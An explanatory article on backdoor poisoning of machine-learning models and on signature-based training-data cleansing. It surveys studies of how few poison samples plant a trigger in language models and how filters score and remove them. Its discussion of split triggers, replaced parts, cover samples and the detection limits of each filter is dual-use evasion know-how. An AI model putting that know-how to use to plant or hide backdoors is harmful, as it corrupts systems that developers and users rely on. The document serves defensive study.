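# Signature-based cleansing of training data, and why split or replaced backdoor triggers get past it

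## Backdoor poisoning and the idea of a signature

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only under a condition they chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by slipping altered samples into the training data, which is called backdoor poisoning. One defence is dataset cleansing, in which the developer looks for suspected poison samples and removes them before the final training run. Signature-based cleansing finds these samples by a recognisable mark, which may be an odd word or a piece of code in the raw data, or a statistical pattern inside a trained model. It is weak against poison if the attacker has divided, varied, replaced or left out the parts that make it recognisable.

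### How a poison sample ties a trigger to a payload

A model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them slightly with each batch of samples. An image classifier learns from labeled pictures, and each training step makes the given labels slightly more probable for those pictures and similar ones. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Developers usually train a language model first on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then on smaller sets of instructions and good answers (post-training, which includes fine-tuning).

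Training picks up any regularity that helps prediction, including one that an outsider has put in the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The patch is the *trigger*, meaning the word, pattern or context in the input that sets off the backdoor. The chosen class is the *payload*, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Each altered image is a *poison sample*.

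*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example in language models. The French team deliberately poisoned its own family of French-English models during pretraining and released them for others to study. The trigger is a sequence of three Latin words, and the payload is a switch of language. One sequence turns English output into French, and another turns it into German. Each poison sample is a natural English text that contains the sequence and then continues in the other language. In almost all the rest of the training data, English follows English. In the German poison samples, the Latin words are the best clue that German is about to begin, so each training step on such a sample strengthens the link between those words and German. Clean text hardly ever contains the sequence, so it does little to weaken the link.

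The team used 25,600 poison samples per trigger, and each model saw each sample once among 2 to 4 trillion training tokens. The trigger words made up at most 0.00005% of those tokens. On 1,000 fresh English documents with a trigger added, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) switched to French in 91.2% of cases and to German in 89.6%. The largest model (24 billion parameters) switched to French in 99.3% of cases and to German in 99.0%.

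*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same models, explains that language switching is a convenient stand-in because a program can measure it and nobody has to train or release a harmful capability. Its resemblance to real attacks is limited, however, because the trigger only redirects the model's existing ability to write French or German. A backdoor involving tools or more diffuse aims may work differently inside the model.

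### What the attacker and the defender can do

Most work on cleansing assumes an attacker who controls a small number of training samples but does not run the training and cannot alter the finished model. The attacker must also keep the model's normal behaviour intact, since a visible fault would give the attack away. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) further assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences the developer might apply. Someone who posts text on the web in the hope that a language-model developer will collect it usually knows much less.

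The defender can read and process the entire dataset and train trial models on it. Qi and colleagues also assume a small reserve of samples known to be clean, as few as 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The defender does not know the trigger, the payload or which samples carry them. Moving second helps the defender somewhat. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then adapt the inspection to the data. However, an attacker who knows the usual filters can prepare for them.

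An attacker could plausibly plant poison in public text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined poison that enters through public discussions online. In a very small model of 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the model's preference for a favoured answer by 3 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% raised it by 18.6 points. The experiment measured a shift in preference rather than a backdoor, so it is mainly evidence about how poison gets into training data. For fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible route, though researchers have studied its feasibility less.

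### How few samples suffice

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, large models are harder to poison because they train on more data, so the attacker must supply more documents. For example, 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or some 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. Souly and colleagues asked whether the attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data.

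They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To measure success, the team appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. A rise above 50 indicated noticeable degradation.

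Poisoning with 100 documents produced no successful backdoor. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not dilute the effect.

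The same pattern held for language switching. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. How often the model switched languages depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples it had seen, whatever their share of the data. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused a switch. In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned samples also mattered most, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

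The figure of 250 does not hold in every setting. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In their language-switching runs, further clean pretraining gradually weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested survival through post-training in models that operate a computer's command line. The backdoors survived clean post-training, but with 2,500 poison documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the payload appeared on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run. For fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples, 1% of the set, produced a mean attack success of 38.8% across twelve models.

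Evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that attacks grew stronger as models went from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, whereas *PoisonForge* found no consistent relation between 2 and 32 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the share of the effect that remained after instruction tuning fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% at 1.3 billion parameters. These results give developers no reason to expect that a larger dataset alone will make the poison ineffective. The Gaperon models, trained on trillions of tokens, support the same conclusion, though their makers used about a hundred times as many poison samples per trigger as Souly and colleagues needed.

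### Scoring, removing and training again

Most cleansing methods share one pipeline. The defender gives every sample a score designed to be higher for poisoned samples, removes the samples with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch on the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes this basic pipeline for image classifiers. The methods differ in how they compute the score.

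A *literal signature* is a fixed string, a code pattern or a text statistic that a filter can find in the raw data. For the Gaperon poison, a defender might search for stray Latin in English documents, or for documents that change language halfway through. The search takes little compute and requires no model, but the defender has to guess what oddity to look for.

A *representation signature* is a statistical mark that poison samples leave in a trained model's internal vectors. A neural network turns every input into a series of these vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar vectors. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, although that model will probably contain the backdoor, then runs every training sample through it and looks for a group whose vectors differ from the rest. This requires an additional training run,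 but the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

Qi and colleagues describe both steps formally. A characteristic function φ turns each sample *x* with its label *y* into a set of measurements, and a decision function ξ turns the measurements into a verdict, 1 for suspected poison and 0 otherwise. Let *P* be the set of poison samples, *C* the set of clean ones and *S* the set that the filter removes. Then

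recall = |*S* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|

false-positive rate = |*S* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. Recall, which Qi and colleagues call the true positive rate, is the share of poison samples that the filter removes. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly removes. For a given φ, the defender wants the ξ with the highest recall whose false-positive rate stays within some limit ε. Researchers can calculate both rates because they planted the poison themselves. A developer with a real dataset cannot, and has to trust that φ measures the right thing.

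Because a backdoor can take so few poisoned documents, a filter needs both a very low false-positive rate and very high recall. If the clean documents in the 260-billion-token dataset were as long as the poison documents of Souly and colleagues, there would be about 155 million of them. A false-positive rate of 1% would then discard about 1.5 million clean documents in a search for 250 poisoned ones. Recall of 90% can also be too low. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90%, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall".

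The third measure is therefore the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the payload. For a classifier, researchers compute it on inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, because an input from the target class would count as a success without any backdoor. For cleansing, the rate after retraining is what matters. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), an image study that presents a method for identifying poison samples, reports several cases in which a model retrained without the detected samples still had a high attack success rate. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports all three measures, along with the retrained model's accuracy on clean inputs, which shows whether the filter removed too much useful data.

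### The assumption behind every signature

The term "signature" comes from anti-virus programs, where it means a characteristic pattern used to detect malicious software. It later spread to intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for attacks. Such systems easily catch known attacks but have difficulty with new ones, for which no pattern exists, according to LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system*. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses "signature-based dataset-cleansing" for methods that filter suspicious sequences out of training data. An anti-virus vendor can extract a signature from a captured virus, but someone cleaning a training set normally has no confirmed poison sample to start from.

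All these filters assume that poison samples share something that clean samples lack. NIST describes data sanitization, its term for cleansing, as relying on the insight that poisoned samples are "typically different" from regular ones. For internal vectors, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this premise the latent separability assumption, which holds that the poison and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in a backdoored model's vectors.

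Defenders have good reason to expect poison samples to share some element, because the samples have to teach the model a single rule, and samples with nothing in common would teach it none. Defenders also can't simply drop this assumption. NIST cites work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, an unusual phrase that reliably precedes German text might be a trigger or the standard opening of a bilingual newsletter. But a particular filter may not measure the shared element the model learns from, and clean samples may contain that element too.

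A backdoor can use some of the same components as a model's normal processing, as the Gaperon models show. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that mattered most for the trigger with those that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Depending on the model and the language, three to six of the top ten were the same, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues infer that methods that look for abnormal internal activity may miss such backdoors. They did not test a cleansing filter, however, and they found that the model detects the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, so the backdoor does leave a trace.

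An attacker can undermine the assumption in several ways. A *split trigger* is divided between different parts of an input, different samples or different contributors, so a search for the whole trigger finds nothing. A *replaced part* is a telling piece of the trigger or payload that the attacker replaces with other content in the training data. *Cover samples* contain all or part of the trigger but keep their correct label or normal output, so the trigger's presence no longer separates samples with the payload from those without it.

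## Filters that search the raw data

String search, static code analysis, near-duplicate removal and text statistics all look for literal signatures. Each looks for a different one, so one filter may easily catch poison that another misses.

### String and regular-expression search

String search looks for a fixed sequence of characters in the text of each sample and lists the samples that contain it. A regular expression widens the search to all strings that fit a pattern. For example, `colou?r` matches both the British and the American spelling, because the question mark makes the `u` optional.

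A developer who knows the trigger or the payload can find the poison files "using simple methods like regular expressions", as Aghakhani and colleagues concede in their work on poisoning models that suggest computer code. The search covers the whole file, including comments, which many code-analysis tools skip.

The number of clean samples lost depends on how common the string is. Aghakhani and colleagues counted natural occurrences of three of their payloads in 18,310 public code repositories with 614,901 files. The payloads occurred 7, 87 and 504 times. If every occurrence were in a separate file, a random sample of 80,000 files would contain about one clean file with the rarest payload and about 66 with the most common one. Even a search for the most common payload would therefore remove less than 0.1% of the sample.

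Even a good guess at the trigger string can fail, because a pattern matches only the wordings it describes. If the trigger is "blue teapot", a search for that phrase misses "a blue china teapot", while a search for "teapot" alone also removes harmless texts about tea. Covering a whole subject takes many patterns. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) compiled about 100 to strip a dataset of references to the United Kingdom, covering words such as "Parliament" and "sterling". A developer could search for the pieces of a split trigger, but ordinary pieces also occur in clean text.

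### Static code analysis

Static analysis examines program code without running it. A tool breaks each file into its grammatical structure, such as function calls and their arguments, and compares that structure with a library of rules, each describing a construction known to be dangerous. It flags any file that matches at least one rule and lists the matching lines. Because a rule can describe structure as well as exact characters, it can still match after someone changes the spacing or renames a variable.

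This filter works well against the original attack on code completion. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that a few specially made files in the training data could lead a model to suggest insecure code. In one example, the model suggested a weak encryption mode to programmers using an encryption library. The attacker could also target one repository or developer, so that the insecure suggestion appeared mainly in their files. The poison files contained the insecure code openly, so the filter can find it.

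Aghakhani and colleagues later re-created the attack with a different payload. They took files that called a safe function for building web pages and replaced the call with an insecure one. Semgrep, a widely used static-analysis tool, already had a public rule for that insecure call, which is an ordinary programming mistake. That rule alone found every poison file, although Schuster and colleagues had found the poisoning defences they tested largely ineffective. Such a rule also flags insecure code that honest programmers wrote, but a developer may want to remove those files anyway.

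The filter can catch a payload only if someone has written a rule for it. The payload need not be a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend the company's own software libraries over a rival's. That code could be correct and secure, so no vulnerability rule would match it. Static analysis can also miss a real flaw if the attacker puts it in a comment or rewrites it in a form the rules do not describe.

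### False alarms when poison is rare

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models on 80,000 files, including 160 poison files. Suppose a developer with such a dataset uses a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The filter removes 144 poison files. It also removes 2% of the 79,840 clean files, or about 1,597. The share of removals that are correct, called precision, is

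144 / (144 + 1,597) ≈ 8%

Clean files outnumber poison files by about 500 to one, so more than nine in ten removals are mistakes even though both rates look good. For half of the removals to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18%.

If the developer discards every flagged file, losing 2% of the clean data will rarely harm the model. But a person who has to check each flagged file will read about twelve files for every poison file they find. In either case, the 16 poison files that the filter missed stay in the dataset.

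### Near-duplicate removal

Language-model developers routinely remove repeated text, since it wastes computation and encourages a model to memorise passages. The same step can catch poison, because an attacker who needs many poison samples may produce them by copying a few. The filter compares pairs of samples. One common score splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words and divides the number of runs that both texts contain by the number of distinct runs in the two together:

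J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of runs in the two texts. A score of 1 means the sets are identical. Two 100-word texts that differ in one word near the middle each have 96 runs of five words. If no run repeats within a text, the two texts share 91 runs and have 101 distinct runs between them, so the score is about 0.90. The developer sets a threshold and keeps one sample from each group of texts whose scores exceed it.

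The 160 poison files of Aghakhani and colleagues would be vulnerable to this filter because they consisted of 16 copies each of ten original files. In two of their attacks the copies were identical, so removing exact duplicates would have cut the 160 files to ten. In another attack the copies differed in one replaced part, so the developer would have needed the looser comparison. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that an attacker could add random comments to make the copies less alike.

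Even when near-duplicate removal works, it leaves one sample from each group, so it reduces the poison without eliminating it. That can still help, since the number of poison samples often determines whether a backdoor forms. The filter does nothing against samples that an attacker wrote separately, because a shared trigger of a few words makes up too little of each text to raise the similarity score.

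### Words that predict a label

Text statistics can reveal a trigger that nobody thought to search for. If the attacker always pairs a word with one label, that word will predict the label unusually well. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, built a filter on this idea. Its input is a labelled dataset, and it scores every word and label with

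z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / *n*)

Here, p is the share of all samples that have the label, *n* is the number of samples that contain the word, and p̂ is the share of those *n* samples that have the label. The denominator is the typical size of the difference between p̂ and p if the word were unrelated to the label. A large z therefore means chance is a poor explanation for the pairing.

In an example dataset of reviews, half the labels are positive. An attacker places a trigger in 100 reviews and labels them all positive. The table shows the score when the trigger is a single unusual word, when it is one of 20 different words that each appear in five of those reviews, and when it is a common word that also appears in 1,000 clean reviews, half of them positive.

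| Trigger | Reviews containing each word | Share labelled positive | z for each word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One unusual word | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| 20 unusual words, five reviews each | 5 | 100% | 2.2 |
| One common word | 1,100 | 54.5% | 3.0 |

A developer who tests 10,000 words should expect some high scores by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, each test can have a false-alarm probability of only 0.05 / 10,000, or five in a million, which corresponds to a z threshold of about 4.4. The single unusual word is far above this threshold, while the divided trigger and the common word are below it. The formula is only approximate for a word with five uses, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. A harmless word's five uses are all positive by chance one time in 32, so among 10,000 such words, about 300 would look just like a piece of the trigger.

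With *k* poison samples and *N* balanced clean uses, the score in this example is *k* / √(*N* + *k*). Clean uses can therefore hide only a small amount of poison. For the common word with 1,000 clean uses, the score would reach 4.4 at about 150 poison samples.

A low score shows that this filter misses the trigger, but only an experiment can show whether a model still learns from the pieces. Five samples per word may be too few for the model as well. The attack is more likely to work if the 20 words share a feature that the model learns and the filter does not count, such as their topic.

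Real datasets need a stricter cut-off because ordinary words also predict labels. For example, "dull" is a good clue that a film review is negative. He and colleagues therefore flagged words whose z-scores were about 18 standard deviations or more from the average z-score. They then removed the samples in which a flagged word appeared with its associated label.

The filter was tested on film reviews, offensive-language detection, news topics and question-answer pairs, with 20% of each training set poisoned. When the triggers were rare inserted words, it removed every poison sample and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 9%, the same as for a model trained on clean data, which misclassifies some of the test reviews anyway. The filter also removed every poison sample when the trigger was a fixed inserted sentence, but on film reviews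 it removed 24.6% of the clean samples too. The trigger sentence for film reviews was about watching a movie, and its ordinary words probably caused many of those false alarms.

Using frequent words as triggers did not help the attacker in these tests. On film reviews, the filter cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 9.2%. This fits the formula, since a 20% poisoning rate on that dataset means more than 13,000 poisoned samples, enough to outweigh the clean uses of most words. The filter can become less reliable at lower poisoning rates. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the filter missed 0.7% of the poisoned film reviews at a 5% poisoning rate and 17.1% at a 1% rate. On the question-answer pairs, it missed only 0.4% at the 1% rate.

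The filter also has to count the right unit. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the attack with rare words succeeded 100% of the time after filtering. The attack had inserted each trigger word at random positions, which spread the evidence over many different pairs. For the attack based on sentence structure, they counted grammatical patterns as well as words. On news topics, this removed about 93% of the poison, up from 74% with the word count alone, but roughly 1,500 poison samples escaped and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

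These tests all used classifiers. A dataset for text generation has no labels, so the developer must first choose a feature of the output, such as its language or a particular phrase, and count how often each input word appears with it. If the developer chooses the wrong feature, the counts won't reveal the trigger's correlation with the output.

### Words that do not fit their surroundings

A meaningless word in the middle of a sentence makes the text harder to predict, and a filter can measure this without any labels. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used GPT-2, an early language model, to compute the perplexity of a sentence, then removed one word at a time and computed it again. The suspicion score of word *i* is

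fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", removing "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable, so "cf" receives a high score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and keeps the rest of the text.

Qi, Chen and colleagues designed the method mainly to clean the inputs of a finished model. On film reviews with one rare trigger word each, it removed about 76% of the trigger words. For every four trigger words it removed, it also deleted about three normal words, but this did little harm. The attack succeeded on 18% of the reviews that had lost their trigger word and on 100% of those that still had it.

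They also tried ONION on training data. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, it lowered the attack success rate by 87 percentage points when the trigger was a rare word and by 77 points when it was a frequent word. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, it lowered the rate by only 3 points, because ONION deleted only some of the sentence's words and the rest still worked as the trigger. Discarding the whole sample would have avoided this problem, but it would also have removed many clean samples, since ONION deletes words from normal texts too.

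ONION has trouble with several odd words together because it removes only one at a time. If two are adjacent, deleting either one still leaves a strange sentence, so neither gets a high score. *BadPre* (2021) tested this on inputs to poisoned models. ONION restored the model's normal accuracy when there was one trigger word, but failed to clean most of the sentences with two adjacent trigger words.

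Results from other groups vary widely. When He and colleagues applied ONION to their poisoned training sets, the attacks still succeeded about 99% of the time on average. The number of triggers may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues used one, three or five triggers in each sample with rare words, while Qi, Chen and colleagues inserted only one in each film review.

Program code is even harder to filter, according to *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Across four coding tasks, ONION flagged an average of 63% to 80% of the clean samples, depending on the task, but only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones, which is worse than choosing samples at random. Code contains many unusual names, and deleting a harmless one can improve the code's predictability more than deleting part of a trigger does.

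Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, report a much better result for ONION, an accuracy of 89% to 91%. They tested it on code altered by methods that rename variables or add unused code until a model makes a mistake. Those alterations vary from sample to sample and need not contain a repeated trigger, so the two studies tested ONION on different tasks. Ghannoum and Ghafari also trained their own detector on examples of altered code. Its accuracy was 90% to 96% on types of alteration included in its training data, but when they left one type out, its accuracy on that type fell to 60.9%.

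### Adding up the evidence across samples

Sun and colleagues kept the idea of deleting one word at a time but changed how the filter uses the scores. Their method, KillBadCode, trains a simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code to predict each token from the three before it. It then deletes each token in the suspect dataset in turn and records how much more predictable the code becomes. It adds up these gains for each distinct token over all samples, takes the ten tokens with the highest totals and removes every sample that contains any of them.

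Summing the scores across the dataset makes a large difference. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a harmless token scored higher than the trigger within a single piece of code, but the trigger was far ahead in the totals. A trigger's total grows every time the attacker uses it, while an odd name that occurs once is counted only once.

Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of poisoning on each of the four coding tasks, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. KillBadCode found all the poison in every test, with an average false-positive rate of 8.3%. One attack varied the trigger by picking a token at random from a set of five for each sample, and another by generating a different piece of unused code each time. KillBadCode still caught both because the variants repeated enough tokens to stand out in the totals. A list of ten tokens can cover five variants, but it might not cover a trigger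 with far more variants if they had no tokens in common.

Sun and colleagues report precision of roughly 90% to 98%, depending on the task, which is consistent with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples. At the 1% poisoning rate they describe, a false-positive rate of 8.3% would mean that only about 11% of the removed samples were poisoned. Removing the data hardly affected the models' accuracy. For a model that detects defects in code, accuracy was 61.7% after cleansing and 61.9% without it, while the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 33.5%. A model trained on clean data gave the attacker's chosen answer 30.8% of the time through ordinary errors.

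The filter's performance is sensitive to the choice of language model and to how it splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues replaced the simple language model with the much larger Code Llama, the filter still found all the poison but flagged 93% of the clean samples. They suggest that a larger model uses more of the surrounding code, so an inserted token disturbs its predictions less and no longer stands out from harmless ones. Tokenization mattered even more. With a coarser tokenizer, recall on the defect-detection task fell from 100% to about 8%.

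Sun and colleagues also tried triggers designed to look more natural, and recall remained around 95%. A very common word is harder for the filter to catch, because it fits into the surrounding code and barely changes how predictable the code is. They used "get", which appears in 61% of the samples in their Python dataset. However, the attack also became weaker, because the model had seen the word in so many clean samples. The attacker therefore has to trade off hiding the trigger against teaching it to the model. KillBadCode is also unsuited to triggers in comments, and it needs code that the developer knows is clean.

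### Language models as judges

Because word counts don't show whether a sentence is appropriate, a developer can instead have a language model check each sample for malicious or suspicious content, and remove the samples it flags. The input is the full text, and the score is the model's rating or verdict. The developer can describe the concern in ordinary language without knowing the exact words of the poison.

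Draganov and colleagues compared a judge with a word-frequency filter on data for fine-tuning language models. The word-frequency filter flags samples with words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. The judge first searched 1,000 samples for suspicious themes, then searched the whole dataset for samples that matched them. When the poison contained a fixed, unusual string, both filters caught every poisoned sample. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean samples, while the judge wrongly flagged 6% of them. Those samples lacked the trigger but had other objectionable content.

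A judge has an advantage when the mark is in the text's meaning. Draganov and colleagues also tested a dataset about Israeli dishes from an earlier study of how narrow training data can change a model's wider behaviour. The word-frequency filter found none of the poison, even with settings tuned to it. A judge found all of it without a false alarm, but it had received a full description of the attack, which a real developer rarely has.

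A judge model's instructions can greatly affect how much poison it catches. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied a form of training in which several participants generate and share answers, so a dishonest participant can slip in poisoned ones. A judge model with 14 billion parameters checked each answer, and any answer it marked as malicious earned no reward in training. The judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned text answers without step-by-step reasoning, but only 3.75% with it.

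Better reasoning does not help a judge when the text contains nothing suspicious. After Draganov and colleagues removed all visible references to the attacker's subject from their own poisoned data, both filters caught less than 6% of it, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The filters flagged clean data about as often.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar limit with poison intended to extract private data from a model that many people had helped to train. After removing duplicates, the study tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge that rated each example on whether it suited the task, answered the request and respected safety and privacy. The poison consisted of relevant, well-formed questions and answers with no harmful content, and most of the filter configurations found none of it. The best filter, an anomaly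 detector applied to the answers alone, missed more than half of the poison. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter, was 0.378. The anomaly detectors' cut-off matched the known share of poison in the original data, which a real developer would not know.

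## Filters that use the model's internal representations

A trigger that looks ordinary in the raw data may still stand out in the internal vectors of a model that has learned to respond to it. When the model gives a poison sample and a clean sample the same label, it does so from different features, and a filter can look for that difference in the vectors.

### The spectral method

Tran and colleagues designed their filter for classifiers. After training a model on the suspect data, the defender records the vector R(*x*) of each training sample *x* at one of the later layers. The defender also sets ε, the largest share of poison expected in a class. The next steps treat each class separately, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker has targeted:

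1. Average the vectors of all samples with that label and subtract the average, R̄, from each vector. Only the differences between samples remain.
2. Find the direction *v* along which these centred vectors vary most. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred vector in each row.
3. Give each sample the score ((R(*x*) − R̄)·*v*)², its squared distance from the average along *v*.
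4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poison samples.

The defender then retrains the model from scratch on what is left.

To see why this can work, suppose each vector has two coordinates. The clean samples centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The poison samples vary in the same way but centre on (10, 0), because the trigger shifts the first coordinate. If 5% of the class is poison, the shift raises the overall variance in the first coordinate to 5.75, so *v* points along that coordinate. A typical poison sample scores about 90, while nearly all clean samples score below 13.

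The method depends on training to produce such a shift. When Tran and colleagues applied the same steps directly to image pixels, the signal was too weak, because one altered pixel accounts for little of the variation among images. But an aeroplane labelled as a bird contradicts the rest of the training data, and the trigger is the only reliable clue to the label. Training therefore increases the trigger's weight until it overrides the aeroplane's features, and by the later layers the single pixel produces a large shift in the vector.

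### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is sure to work. Let *d* be the distance between the average clean vector and the average poison vector, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

*d*² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is now the actual share of poison in the class, then some cut-off along *v* separates the groups well. Less than a share ε of the clean samples lies beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poison samples falls short of it.

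The poison share matters because a small group adds little to the overall variance. Along the line between the two averages, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance. Under the condition, this is almost 6σ² when ε is small. That outweighs the variation within either group, so *v* has to point roughly towards the poison.

At ε = 5%, *d* must be at least √(6 / 0.05) ≈ 11 times σ. At ε = 0.2%, the share of poison files in the code dataset of Aghakhani and colleagues, the minimum is about 55 times σ. For 250 poison documents among 155 million, treated as a single class, it would be about 1,900 times σ.

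The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter can succeed when the groups are much closer together than the condition requires. In the two-coordinate example, the distance is about 7σ, yet the filter separates the groups easily at 5% poison. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant in the formula. Their measurements of two attacks on real images, assuming 500 poison images in each, imply distances of about 4σ and 6σ, while the condition requires about 8σ. The filter still removed at least 493 of the 500 poison images in every reported test on their main type of network.

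The method can fail when the poison adds too little variance to determine *v*. If the poison share in the example falls from 5% to 0.2%, the variance in the first coordinate is 1.2, less than the 2 in the second. *v* then points along the second coordinate, where poison and clean samples look the same, so the filter can't separate them even though they are still 10 units apart in the first.

### Results on small images

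The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues marked images from one class with a pixel or a small shape and added them to the training set under another class's label. With 250 poison images, the attack success rate before filtering ranged from 74% to almost 100%. After filtering and retraining, it was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

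Stronger backdoors were easier to remove. Whenever 250 poison images gave an attack success rate of at least 95%, the filter missed at most one of them. In the weakest attack, it missed 57, but these were too few to restore the backdoor. The retrained model misclassified 2% of the triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a clean model.

The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied. They tested triggers on cars labelled as pets and on pets labelled as cars, and the filter missed at most six poison images in any run.

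However, it also removes many clean images. A defender who allows for 500 poison images removes 750 from each of the ten classes, 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these are clean, a false-positive rate of 14%. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed in these experiments, but it might fall more with a dataset that has many rare and useful samples.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering looks for two groups instead of one unusual direction. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reduce each vector from the model's last hidden layer to ten numbers. They then split each class into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that divides samples into a chosen number of clusters and keeps each sample close to the centre of its cluster. They hope that one of the two clusters will contain the poisoned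 samples.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- Retrain without one cluster and let the new model classify it. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, while poison samples mostly get the label of the class they came from.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with at least 30% of the samples in the smaller cluster, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
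- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that the class really contains two groups.

Retraining was the most reliable test. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues divided the number of samples that the retrained model assigned to their labeled class by the number it assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, while the silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped. Retraining takes much more computation, though, especially if the defender has to repeat it for many classes.

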